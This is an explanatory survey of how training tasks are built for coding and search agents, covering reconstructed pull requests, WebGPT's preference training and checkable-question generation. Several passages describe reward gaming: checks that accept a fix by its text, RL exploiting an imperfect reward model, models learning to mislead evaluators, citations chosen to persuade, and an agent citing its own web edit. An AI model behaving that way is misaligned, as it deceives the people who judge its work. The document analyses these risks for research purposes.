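
Suppose the `median` function belongs to a public project. A user reports its bug in an issue, and a maintainer merges a pull request that corrects the function and adds a test for lists of even length. To make a task, a pipeline separates the fix from the new test and restores the project to its state just before the merge. It then installs the project's dependencies (the other packages it needs), adds the new test and runs the whole test suite twice.

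| Without the fix | With the fix | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Kept as a fail-to-pass test |
| Passes | Passes | Kept as a pass-to-pass test |
| Fails | Fails | Discarded |
| Passes | Fails | Discarded |

The test for even-length lists is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether the agent has fixed the bug. The tests for odd-length lists and for the rest of the project are pass-to-pass tests, which catch a repair that breaks something else. The agent earns the reward only if its repair passes all of these tests.

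A pull request with no fail-to-pass test can't become a task, because the tests can't distinguish the broken code from the repaired code. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a collection of tasks from Python projects, with a median of 2 fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests per task. The original changes touched a median of three files and added a median of 43 lines.

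The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used this method for GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters that they released in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report, describes how rules and a language model first filtered pairs of issues and pull requests and sorted them into bug fixes, new features, reorganisations of existing code and other changes. A system called RepoLaunch then worked out how to install each project and which commands run its tests. Test programs print their results in many formats, so a language model wrote functions to extract the passes and failures. The pipeline produced more than 10,000 working environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby.

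The team also collected about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests as plain text for an earlier stage of training, roughly a thousand times the number of environments. A model can be trained on the text of an old pull request even if the software no longer runs.

### Getting old software to run

Installation is hard because a project's requirements may be spread across its instructions, package lists, build scripts and source code, which can contradict one another. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a package list that leaves out a system library. An environment can also appear to work while its test program silently skips tests because an optional package is missing. The paper's system of cooperating agents built working environments for an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects. The general coding agents Codex and Claude Code averaged 23.5 with the same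 language models, but used between a tenth and half as many tokens.

Setting up every task with the same fixed steps takes fewer resources. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) chose the Python version from the year of each change, installed the listed packages and then dealt with any missing modules. This worked for 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks, or 60%.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that can switch a project between its broken and fixed versions. The agent writes a test script, runs it on both versions and revises it until it fails on the broken version and passes on the fixed one. On a held-out set of pull requests, these repeated checks raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%. In a separate benchmark of eight language groups, the team's own model succeeded on 85% of Python changes but only 58% of those in C and C++.

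A script can meet this condition without testing anything. One of the agent's scripts searched the source file for the text of the fix. Such a check would reject a correct repair with different wording and accept broken code that contained the right phrase. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect each script and reject those that did not run the code. On their benchmark, this inspection lowered Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 85.0% to 77.8%, eliminating about one in twelve of its apparent successes.

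### How the supply grew

The first training collections were small or drew on few projects. *MEnvAgent* (2026) attributes the limited scale of SWE-Gym (2024) to manual curation. *R2E-Gym* (2025) turned to synthetic tasks, and SWE-smith (2025) planted bugs in working projects. SWE-rebench reconstructed real changes automatically and collected about 21,300 tasks from 3,500 Python repositories. The largest collections appeared in early 2026. Fu, Wu and colleagues built one of them, OpenSWE, in about two weeks on 64 machines (*daVinci-Env*, 2026).

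| Collection | Source of tasks | Repositories | Tasks | Share of candidates that became tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Merged changes | 11 | 2,400 | – |
| *R2E-Gym* | Synthetic | 10 | 4,600 | – |
| SWE-smith | Planted bugs | 128 | 50,000 | – |
| *GLM-5* | Merged changes | Thousands | Over 10,000 | – |
| SWE-Universe | Merged changes | 52,960 | 807,693 | 75.9% of about 1 million |
| Scale-SWE, from Zhao and colleagues | Merged changes | 5,200 | 100,000 | About 10% of 1 million |
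| OpenSWE | Merged changes | 12,800 | 45,320 | 7.9% of 572,114 |

The percentages in the last column depend on how much each group filtered before building environments. Chen and colleagues began with 33.3 million pull requests and discarded about 97% before trying to build anything. About 2% of the original 33.3 million became tasks, close to the 1.7% for Zhao and colleagues, who began with 6 million. Zhao and colleagues built environments for at most ten pull requests per repository. They ran the others in the environment built for the nearest pull request and dropped any whose tests failed there. This greatly reduces the number of environments to build but probably loses some good tasks.

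### Planted bugs, shared bases and whole projects

SWE-smith avoids most of the installation work by altering code in projects that already run. If an alteration makes an existing test fail, the altered project becomes a task whose solution is already known. However, artificial bugs differ from real ones. When Zhao and colleagues had a language model sort the bugs in several collections into ten categories, SWE-smith's were heavily skewed towards logic errors, with few of the mismatched interfaces and inconsistent internal states that occur in large projects.

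In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the real bugs while sharing environments. They take a current version of the project that works and undo an old fix in it. If $H$ is the healthy version, $D$ the patch that brings the problem back and $G$ the patch that removes it again, the sequence is

$$H \xrightarrow{\;D\;} C \xrightarrow{\;G\;} H'$$

The agent starts from $C$. The tests for the original problem must pass on $H$ and $H'$ but fail on $C$, while the other tests must pass on all three.

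The code around an old fix has often changed since, so the system tries three methods in turn. Reversing the original patch produced 95 tasks. Finding the corresponding block in the current file and restoring its earlier form produced another 190, and an agent that rewrites the code produced 615. The system recovered 900 of 1,130 changes in total. Of 621 bug fixes, it recovered 500, while SWE-smith's method of undoing old pull requests recovered 387.

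The 900 tasks share 388 environments. Sharing them cut setup time per task from 3.6 hours to 1.5 and storage by 71%, but total cost fell by only 11%, partly because the rewriting agent is expensive. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both the original and the reconstructed versions, and individual outcomes matched 89.7% of the time. The reconstruction seems to preserve difficulty, though Qi and colleagues did not test whether training on these tasks works as well as training on the originals.

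*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), published in November, describes RepoFactory, which asks the agent to write an entire project from a specification. The median project has 26 source files and 4,200 lines of code. An environment is valid only if the original project gets full marks and the empty workspace gets none. An agent then revises the project, its specification and its tests for up to 12 rounds to raise

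$$Q = A \cdot \frac{R}{N^2} \cdot \big(\log_{10} L + \log_{10}(1+D) - 2\big)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a valid environment and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of functions, and $R$ counts the ordered pairs in which one function can reach another through calls, with each function also paired with itself. $L$ is the number of lines, and here $D$ is the number of packages the project directly requires. A project with 4,200 lines and nine required packages scores 2.62 on the last factor. If it has 100 functions and 500 connected pairs, the middle factor is 0.05.

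The formula favours large projects with closely connected parts, and it takes little compute because no model has to attempt the task. It measures usefulness only indirectly, but size does track difficulty. The model that supplied the training examples got full marks on 23.0% of attempts in the fifth of environments with the lowest size factor and 13.4% in the fifth with the highest. In a sample of 500 repositories, repairing faulty environments raised the number of usable ones from 169 to 347. The finished collection has 10,159 environments. Some of their content is artificial because the revising agent may change the original code.

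### Three uses for the attempts

Developers use attempts at these tasks in mid-training, filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In mid-training, which comes between general pretraining and post-training, a model learns to predict a large body of specialised text. Most of the experiments report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked Python issues, so one percentage point is five issues.

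| Training added | Model | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, before the same fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-72B | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| Mid-training, before the same fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 22.0% | 64.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning | SWE-Master-32B | 57.8% | 61.4% |

The mid-training results come from *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which collected 18,500 passing and 55,500 failing trajectories by running the model GLM-4.6 up to four times on each task. It mixed these with 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, arranged in the order an agent would work: the issue, then the relevant files, then the edits. After mid-training, it fine-tuned the models on the passing trajectories alone.

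Most of the mid-training text was pull requests, so the gains in the table can't all be due to the attempts. Adding attempts to the full set of pull requests raised the final score by 0.3 points for the larger model and 2.0 for the smaller. Adding them to only the Python pull requests raised it by 1.3 and 0.7 points. The experiment does not show how much the failures contributed, because the researchers always added passing and failing attempts together. Mid-training helped far more when the later fine-tuning was weak. When fine-tuning used a small public set of SWE-smith trajectories, mid-training raised the larger model's score from 38.0% to 46.4%.

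Chen and colleagues used only successful attempts for mid-training, 500,000 in all, totaling 30 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning usually excludes the environment's replies from the loss, but they included them so that the model would also learn to predict what commands return. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61%. They did not run a comparison with the replies masked, so it is unclear whether including them helped.

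The largest gain in the table came from filtered fine-tuning of a model that had little skill at these tasks. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 make five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks and trained the smaller model on the 71,498 attempts that passed. When they applied the same procedure to SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, the model reached 54.8% and 54.6%, respectively. They conclude that models learn more from real changes than from planted bugs. The results support this, since SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym but did no better. But five attempts per task on SWE-Gym could produce at most 12,000 trajectories, so their own collection may have done better partly because it provided more training data.

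Passing trajectories often contain mistakes that the agent later corrected. GLM-5's developers kept these mistakes in the text but masked them from the loss, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

For reinforcement learning, GLM-5's developers compared attempts within a group, as in GRPO, but did not divide by the standard deviation. Like the Amazon team, they excluded attempts in which the sandbox crashed. If more than half the group remained, they filled the gaps with copies of valid attempts; otherwise, they dropped the group. Chen and colleagues also used their environments for reinforcement learning, after removing tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. The figures for SWE-Master, which Fu and colleagues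 list among their comparisons, give a better idea of what reinforcement learning adds after fine-tuning.

### Vague issues and faulty tests

Developers write issues for colleagues who know the project, and tests for the particular fix they merged, so the two don't always match. Fu and colleagues describe a task they class as unsolvable because the issue asks for a check on a full commit hash (the code that identifies a saved change), while the test uses its first seven characters. Another issue names the file and the exact string to replace, which leaves the agent almost nothing to work out.

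A test may also call a new function by a name that the issue never mentions. A correct repair then fails unless the agent guesses the name, and reinforcement learning rewards the guess. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro read each task's tests and write a new description that stated any interface they require, without hinting at how to write the code. GLM-5's developers added missing requirements to their tasks, and RepoFactory checks that each specification covers everything the original tests import.

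Four senior doctoral students checked 100 of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues made and found 94 valid. Given the sample size, the true share of faulty tasks could plausibly be between 3% and 12%, or 3,000 to 12,000 tasks in the whole collection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks have ambiguous descriptions, unsuitable environments or mismatched tests. The agent they built to find such tasks agreed with human labels only 78.7% of the time, so it can't clean the collection reliably. A validated task may also stop working on another system. When Fu and colleagues ran SWE-rebench on their own machines, they dropped about 12% of the tasks because the original fix no longer passed the tests.

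Trying the tasks removes many of the bad ones. Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 make four attempts at each task and kept the passing attempts only where one or two of the four succeeded. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance of keeping a task is

$$4p(1-p)^3 + 6p^2(1-p)^2$$

which is 63% for $p = 0.5$, 34% for $p = 0.1$ and 5% for $p = 0.9$. Impossible tasks disappear, along with most trivial ones. But the filter also removes many sound but difficult tasks, and it can keep a task that agents pass only by guessing a name. About 9,000 of the 45,320 environments supplied the final training set. The main experiments include no run without the filter, so they don't show how much it helped.

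Overlap with benchmarks inflates the scores that researchers use to judge the data. Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that also appear in benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues and *daVinci-Dev* excluded every repository in SWE-bench Verified, which is safer because a model can learn a project's layout and conventions from its other fixes. Neither rule removes overlap from the base model's pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues also deleted each project's later history from the sandbox so that agents couldn't look up the original fix.

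### More environments or more attempts?

Scores usually rise as a collection grows, but larger collections also supply more training examples. The model trained on RepoFactory scored 36.5% on NL2Repo, a benchmark of building whole projects, when trained on about 3,000 environments, and 46.4% when trained on 5,577. The larger set also had more trajectories, about two per environment. Fu and colleagues report steady improvement with no sign of levelling off, but they plot it against training steps. Five passes through their 13,000 trajectories in batches of 128 take about 508 steps, which is roughly where their curves end, so the later gains may come partly from repeating the same examples.

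*From Repositories to Training Environments* also compares collections using about 11,000 trajectories from each and the same starting model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The repository counts below are for the whole public collections.

| Training data | Repositories | SWE-bench Verified | NL2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8% | 23.8% |
| R2E-Gym | 10 | 62.0% | 22.6% |
| SWE-smith | 128 | 59.4% | 22.6% |
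| Scale-SWE | 1,200 | 56.2% | 24.0% |
| SWE-rebench-v2 | 2,700 | 62.4% | 24.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 3,500 | 68.8% | 23.1% |
| OpenSWE | 12,800 | 64.6% | 25.2% |
| RepoFactory | 5,577 environments | 72.2% | 46.4% |

Variety alone doesn't guarantee a better model. Training on R2E-Gym's ten repositories led to a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than training on Scale-SWE's 1,200, and five of the six older collections lowered the model's score. The starting model was already good at repairing issues, so it may have had little left to learn from imitating more repairs. RepoFactory's large lead on NL2Repo is less surprising, because its training tasks are of the same kind. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that the model learned something general from the longer projects.

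None of these studies ran the clean test, which would compare one attempt at each of 10,000 tasks with ten attempts at each of 1,000. The closest result is from GameSmith, where more kinds of game helped even with the number of records held constant, but games are far simpler than software projects.

Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 on building environments, or about $20 each, and $576,000 on making and selecting attempts. They made at least four attempts per environment, so each attempt cost at most about $3.20 on average. A new environment therefore costs at least as much as six more attempts at an existing one. Extra attempts are most useful on hard tasks that have not yet produced a success. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, five attempts have a 23% chance of including a success, and twenty have a 64% chance. After five attempts at each RepoFactory environment, 45% of the environments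 had still contributed nothing to the training set.

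## WebGPT: human demonstrations and preferences in a text browser

Tests can show whether a code fix works, but no program can fully check an answer to a question such as "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" People have to judge whether the answer is accurate, clear and useful. *WebGPT* (2021), by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main language model at the time, to research questions in a text-only web browser. People first showed the model how to browse, then compared pairs of answers and judged which was better.

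### A browser made of text

A program sends the model's queries to Bing, reduces each web page to plain text and shows the model one part at a time. The model replies with a command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and opens the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens the link with a given number |
| Find in page | Scrolls to the next occurrence of some text |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
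| Scrolled up, Scrolled down, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write an answer or to reject the question as nonsense or controversial |

Any other text is an invalid action, which uses up one of the 100 actions allowed and has no other effect.

WebGPT starts each step with a fresh context, whereas coding agents usually keep their whole history. The model receives a summary containing the question, the passages quoted so far, a list of past actions, the current page's title and visible text, and the number of actions left. In the crow example, the list shows a search, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", a quotation and a return to the search results, with 96 actions remaining. The model no longer has access to any text it read on that page but did not quote, unless it opens the page again.

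The harness accepts a quotation only if the text occurs on the current page, ignoring differences in case and spacing. This prevents the model from inventing quotations, though it can still misunderstand them. The harness stores each accepted passage with the page's title and domain. Browsing ends when the model chooses to stop, runs out of actions or reaches the limit on the total length of its references. If the model has saved at least one passage, it then receives the question and the references and writes its answer.

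The team also had to keep the model from copying answers. Most of the questions came from Reddit, so the browser removed all links to Reddit and to the question site Quora. It also showed an error message in place of any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or a stored reference answer.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could not use this browser at first because it had not learned the format of the commands. Contractors therefore researched questions in a graphical version with nearly the same information and actions, while software recorded their commands as demonstrations. For the second dataset, contractors compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references. Models of various sizes generated most of these answers.

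| | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 6,209 | 21,548 |
| Share with questions from ELI5 | 92% | 98% |
| Average time for each | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total working time | About 1,550 hours | About 3,600 hours |

ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The remaining questions included trivia and school science. The team hired 56 contractors, most with a university degree, and paid them by the hour. Five of them supplied about half of the data, so the model learned largely from the habits and tastes of a few people.

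### Why references made judging possible

Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim in an answer. The contractors did no research of their own. An answer may contain a dozen claims, some of them vague or technical, so checking each one independently would be slow, and two careful people might still disagree.

In the full procedure, contractors rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was, and then chose the better answer overall. Under the instructions, unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. Extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material counted for less. For most of the project, contractors could skip everything but the overall choice in 90% of comparisons.

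Training used only that overall choice, reduced to better, worse or equal. The team tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did. The team argues that references make judgments less noisy. This is plausible, but the study had no control group that judged the same answers without references.

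### Four uses of the data

The team trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. It used separate sets of questions for cloning, the reward model and reinforcement learning.

**Behaviour cloning** trained GPT-3 to predict the demonstrators' commands. The team decided when to stop training partly by using a reward model to score the resulting answers. These scores usually kept improving after GPT-3 had stopped getting better at predicting commands in held-out demonstrations.

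**The reward model** started from the cloned model, with its final layer replaced so that it produced a single number for a question and an answer with references. It learned from about 16,000 comparisons, and the team kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. The scores form an Elo scale, named after the rating system used in chess, on which only differences matter. As with InstructGPT's reward model, the logistic function turns a difference in scores into a preference rate, so a preference rate $P$ corresponds to a difference of

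$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A 1-point difference in score means a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer. A tie counts as a 50% preference for each answer, which moves their scores closer together.

**Reinforcement learning** with PPO started from the cloned model. The reward was the reward model's score at the end of the episode, minus a KL penalty on each token with a coefficient of 0.02. For the largest model, the team stopped training when the policy's KL divergence from the cloned model reached about 12 nats per episode (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms). At that point, the penalty subtracted about $0.02 \times 12 = 0.24$ points from the reward.

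Because browsing was slow and each round of PPO took several hours, the team had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after every full episode. Writing the answer took far fewer steps than browsing but accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward. The extra answers roughly doubled what the model learned from each episode.

For **best-of-n sampling**, which the paper calls rejection sampling, the model researched each question 4, 16 or 64 times. Each attempt can take up to 100 browsing actions, so a single answer chosen from 64 attempts can take up to 6,400.

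To tune $n$, the team needed to estimate how good the selected answers were. The reward model that does the selecting can't supply a fair estimate, because the winners include answers it happens to overrate. The team therefore trained a second, "validation" reward model on separate data. It also avoided generating new answers for each value of $n$. Instead, it generated $N$ answers once and ranked them from worst to best by the first reward model's score. Among all the possible groups of $n$ answers, the one in place $k$ comes top in a share

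$$w_k = \binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging the validation scores with these shares as weights estimates how good the best of $n$ would be.

With four answers and $n = 2$, there are six pairs. The top answer ranks higher in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so their validation scores get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Estimates calculated this way matched human preferences well up to $n = 64$.

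### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning

People preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to the cloned model's single answers 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was little better than using best-of-n alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Best-of-64 uses far more computation for each answer. The web is also unpredictable, and a model that makes many attempts can visit more sites and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by cloned models, with and without best-of-n, which may have made it easier to exploit by reinforcement learning. Finally, reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs almost none. When the two are combined, best-of-n has less variety to choose from because reinforcement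 learning makes a model's attempts more alike.

The comparison is lopsided, since one side had 64 attempts and the other had one. When a developer can make only one attempt per question, reinforcement learning is the method that helps. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even four attempts gave a significant boost. Careful tuning of the baseline, the cloned model, closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and reinforcement learning.

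Best-of-n also moves a model's answers away from its original distribution, by

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.2 nats for $n = 64$. Best-of-64 therefore gained more than reinforcement learning with about a quarter of the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL to compare methods in this way, because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward at all. The same formula shows the limits of best-of-n. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 attempts at each question.

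Gao and colleagues measured both methods in a setting without browsing. A large reward model stood in for people and labelled the data for smaller ones, so the researchers could track the "true" score cheaply while they optimised against an imperfect copy. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

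Both curves rise and then fall as the policy increasingly exploits the copy's mistakes. Reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in this setting, so the WebGPT result is probably due in large part to browsing, where a second search can turn up a better page. The result doesn't establish that best-of-n is generally the better method.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain also depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence allowed in nats. For WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 9.7. Taken at face value, this means that reinforcement learning, at 12 nats, diverged further than the data could support, while best-of-64 stayed well below 9.7. This fits the suggestion that reinforcement learning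 was exploiting the reward model, but only loosely, because the law ignores constant factors and Aouad and colleagues tested it on models that did not browse. The law also implies that extra comparisons soon add little, since doubling the 16,000 would raise the limit on the gain by only about 3.5%.

### How many demonstrations would match best-of-64?

*WebGPT* reports that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points on the Elo scale. Doubling the policy's parameters added about 0.09. The preference rates for the other two methods translate into the same units:

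$$\log\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32$$

Matching best-of-64 by cloning alone would therefore take $0.75 / 0.13 \approx 5.8$ doublings, or about 345,000 demonstrations. At 15 minutes each, that is 86,000 hours of work. The comparisons that trained the reward model took about 2,700 hours. Matching reinforcement learning would take about 2.5 doublings, or 35,000 demonstrations.

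The trend is unlikely to hold that far. The team measured it between one eighth of the demonstrations and the full set, which is only three doublings. Imitation also has a natural ceiling. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, a lead of 0.24 points. If the differences add up, the cloned model was about 0.5 points below the demonstrators. Perfect imitation would close that gap after about four doublings and then have nothing better to copy. (A cloned model could still do slightly better than its demonstrators by making fewer random slips.)

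Preference data avoids this limit because people can recognise better answers than they would have written. But best-of-64 gets its advantage by doing 64 rounds of research for every question, whereas a model trained on more demonstrations would need only one.

### Results against people

The 56% result compares the best model with people who used the same browser. On factual accuracy alone, the model and the people were about equal. The labellers followed the same instructions as those who supplied the reward model's training data, so the result shows the model did well by OpenAI's criteria, which other readers might not share.

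A second test addressed this problem. The team removed the references from the model's answers and hired new contractors to compare them with the highest-voted replies on Reddit, giving the contractors only brief instructions. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system had won 23% of such comparisons, though it used much less computation.

Nakano and colleagues nevertheless consider the first test more meaningful. Without references, the contractors had trouble checking facts. The Reddit replies also had a recognisable style, and many questions had attracted only a few low-effort replies. Finally, people go to ELI5 for original, simple explanations, which the contractors' instructions did not ask for.

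The model was weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. It answered a question about whether a wish made in a dream will come true by saying that the power of thought can make wishes come true. The team blames unreliable web pages and the difference between these questions and the training questions.

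### References that persuade

Checking an answer against its references works only if the references are a fair sample of the evidence. WebGPT's labellers saw only the passages the model had chosen. Training therefore rewards a model for choosing passages that labellers will find convincing, even if most of the evidence contradicts them. OpenAI saw early signs of this and expected it to get worse as models improved. It proposed debate as one remedy, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

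In early observations, the model usually accepted assumptions built into a question and looked for support for them. The team tested this with ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, writing a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each, such as the affirming "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models refuted the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on that.

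The model's answers also reflected assumptions that were not in the questions. When the team asked it 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on any other named culture.

Later research supports the concern about persuasion. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analysed 12,652 votes by people who compared answers from two AI search systems. In its statistical model, citations that supported the accompanying claim had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant citations 0.273, so voters rewarded both almost equally. The finding is a correlation and rests on about 800 conversations in which a language model judged whether each citation was relevant. The voters were also ordinary users, whereas OpenAI had told its contractors to check whether claims were supported. A reward model trained on such votes could easily learn to reward citations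 whether or not they support the claim.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on a perfect one, which reflected whether the answer was right. Models trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. With the perfect reward, models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in wrong answers that evaluators accepted was much smaller. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves as unsure. Either approval or accuracy can evidently rise without the other, so a high preference rate such as WebGPT's 69% is weak evidence of accuracy.

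References can mislead readers as well as labellers. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made the remaining ones seem authoritative, and the team warned that people might rely too much on its answers.

### Live web access during training

WebGPT used the live web during and after training, which gave it current information but also meant that its actions could affect the outside world. Nakano and colleagues note that a model able to fill in web forms could, for example, edit a Wikipedia article and then quote its own edit as a reliable source. Even without a demonstration, if the model did this once by chance and labellers or a reward model rated the result highly, reinforcement learning would make it more likely to do it again.

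The team judged this risk to be very low for WebGPT, which could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. OpenAI acknowledged that even following a link can have side effects, but GPT-3 did not seem nearly capable enough to exploit them. For more capable models, the team wanted developers to have stronger evidence of safety before giving a model web access, even during training. It also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it tries to exploit its access. The 2026 incidents involving agents with network access have given this warning more weight.

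### The released comparisons

OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, and catalogs such as *awesome llm human preference datasets* still list them as open data for training reward models. Each record contains a question, two answers with their quotations, and a score for the strength of the preference. The records omit the searches and clicks that led to the quotations, so they can help train a model to judge answers but not to browse.

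The comparisons were also expensive. Each took an educated person ten minutes, and another labeller would agree with the judgment only about three times in four. Later developers of search agents have largely avoided this expense by choosing questions with short answers that a program or a language model can check.

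## Search agents trained on questions with checkable answers

Search agents can learn without human comparisons if their training questions are hard to answer but easy to check. The answer might be a name or a year, which a program can instantly compare with a stored answer, even if the agent needed fifty searches to find it. Such questions are scarce and slow to write by hand, so developers increasingly have language models generate them from web pages.

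### Building a question backwards

The usual method starts from the answer. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, pick a target, such as a film, and then find three or four people or things connected with it. Let $C_i$ be the set of possible targets that fit clue $i$, and let $f$ give the answer for each target. The clues must satisfy

$$|f(C_i \cap C_j)| \ge 2 \;\text{ for every pair}, \qquad \bigcap_i C_i = \{t\}$$

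so that any two clues leave at least two possible answers and all the clues together leave only the target $t$.

In an invented example, the target is the Orrin Bridge and the answer is 1931, the year it opened. Three web pages link the bridge to an engineer, a quarry and a painter.

| Source page | Bridges it mentions | Fact from a further page |
|---|---|---|
| Biography of Clara Voss, engineer | Orrin (1931), Pell (1924), Lund (1937) | She trained as a clockmaker |
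| History of the Tarn quarry | Orrin, Pell, Mire (1912) | It closed after a flood on 12 March 1953 |
| Catalogue of Emil Sand, painter | Orrin, Lund, Mire | His studio burned down when he was 28 |

Voss and the quarry leave Orrin and Pell, Voss and Sand leave Orrin and Lund, and the quarry and Sand leave Orrin and Mire. Only Orrin fits all three. A question that gave the three names would still be easy, because an agent could type them into a search engine. The generator therefore replaces each name with the fact from the further page and makes the dates vaguer:

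*An engineer who had trained as a clockmaker designed a bridge with stone from a quarry that closed after a flood in the 1950s. A painter who lost his studio to a fire before he was 30 made a picture of it. In what year did the bridge open?*

Vague clues can fit more than one answer, since another clockmaker may also have designed bridges. Chen and colleagues have one agent look for rival answers before it sees the stored one, while another measures how often it can solve the question. The system restores a detail if the first agent finds a rival, and weakens a clue if the question is too easy. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), from the company MiroMind, adds a step that rewrites a description if a language model can name the original person or place from it alone. None of these checks can prove that an answer is unique, because the agents examine only a small part of the web.

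Huawei's *SearchArt* (2026) filters the finished questions in three steps. A baseline model first tries each question several times without tools, and the team drops or demotes any it answers correctly even once. The same model then tries with search. Questions it solves at most half the time go to a stronger agent, and the team discards any that this agent never solves. This last step removes broken questions, along with sound ones that are too hard for the stronger agent.

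SearchArt also aims for questions whose evidence is scattered over many sources. It measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the number of facts per source by the mean. That ratio is 0 when five sources supply one fact each, and it rises when one source supplies most of the facts. As printed, the formula therefore gives high scores to concentrated evidence, which is the opposite of the aim.

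### Search-R1: learning to search from the final answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Search-R1* that a model can learn through reinforcement learning to search, without demonstrations. They took their questions from two existing collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

The model writes out its reasoning and, when it needs a fact, puts a query between two markers. The harness stops the model there, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts them between another pair of markers. The model can then search again or put its final answer between answer markers. If it does neither, the harness inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and the model should rethink. The episode ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit.

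The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the stored one exactly and 0 otherwise, so good queries and correct formatting earn no reward by themselves. Exact matching takes little compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. SearchArt first tries rules such as exact or numerical matching and uses a model judge only when they are inconclusive.

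Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved passages from the loss and tested the effect with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Averaged over seven sets of questions, its accuracy was 43.1% with the passages excluded and 34.3% with them included. A model of the same size scored 30.4% without this training when it was given relevant passages before answering. Including the passages in the loss cut the trained model's gain over that score by more than two-thirds.

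| Method | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Passages supplied once, no training | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Repeated searching, no training (better of two methods) | 23.9% | 25.5% |
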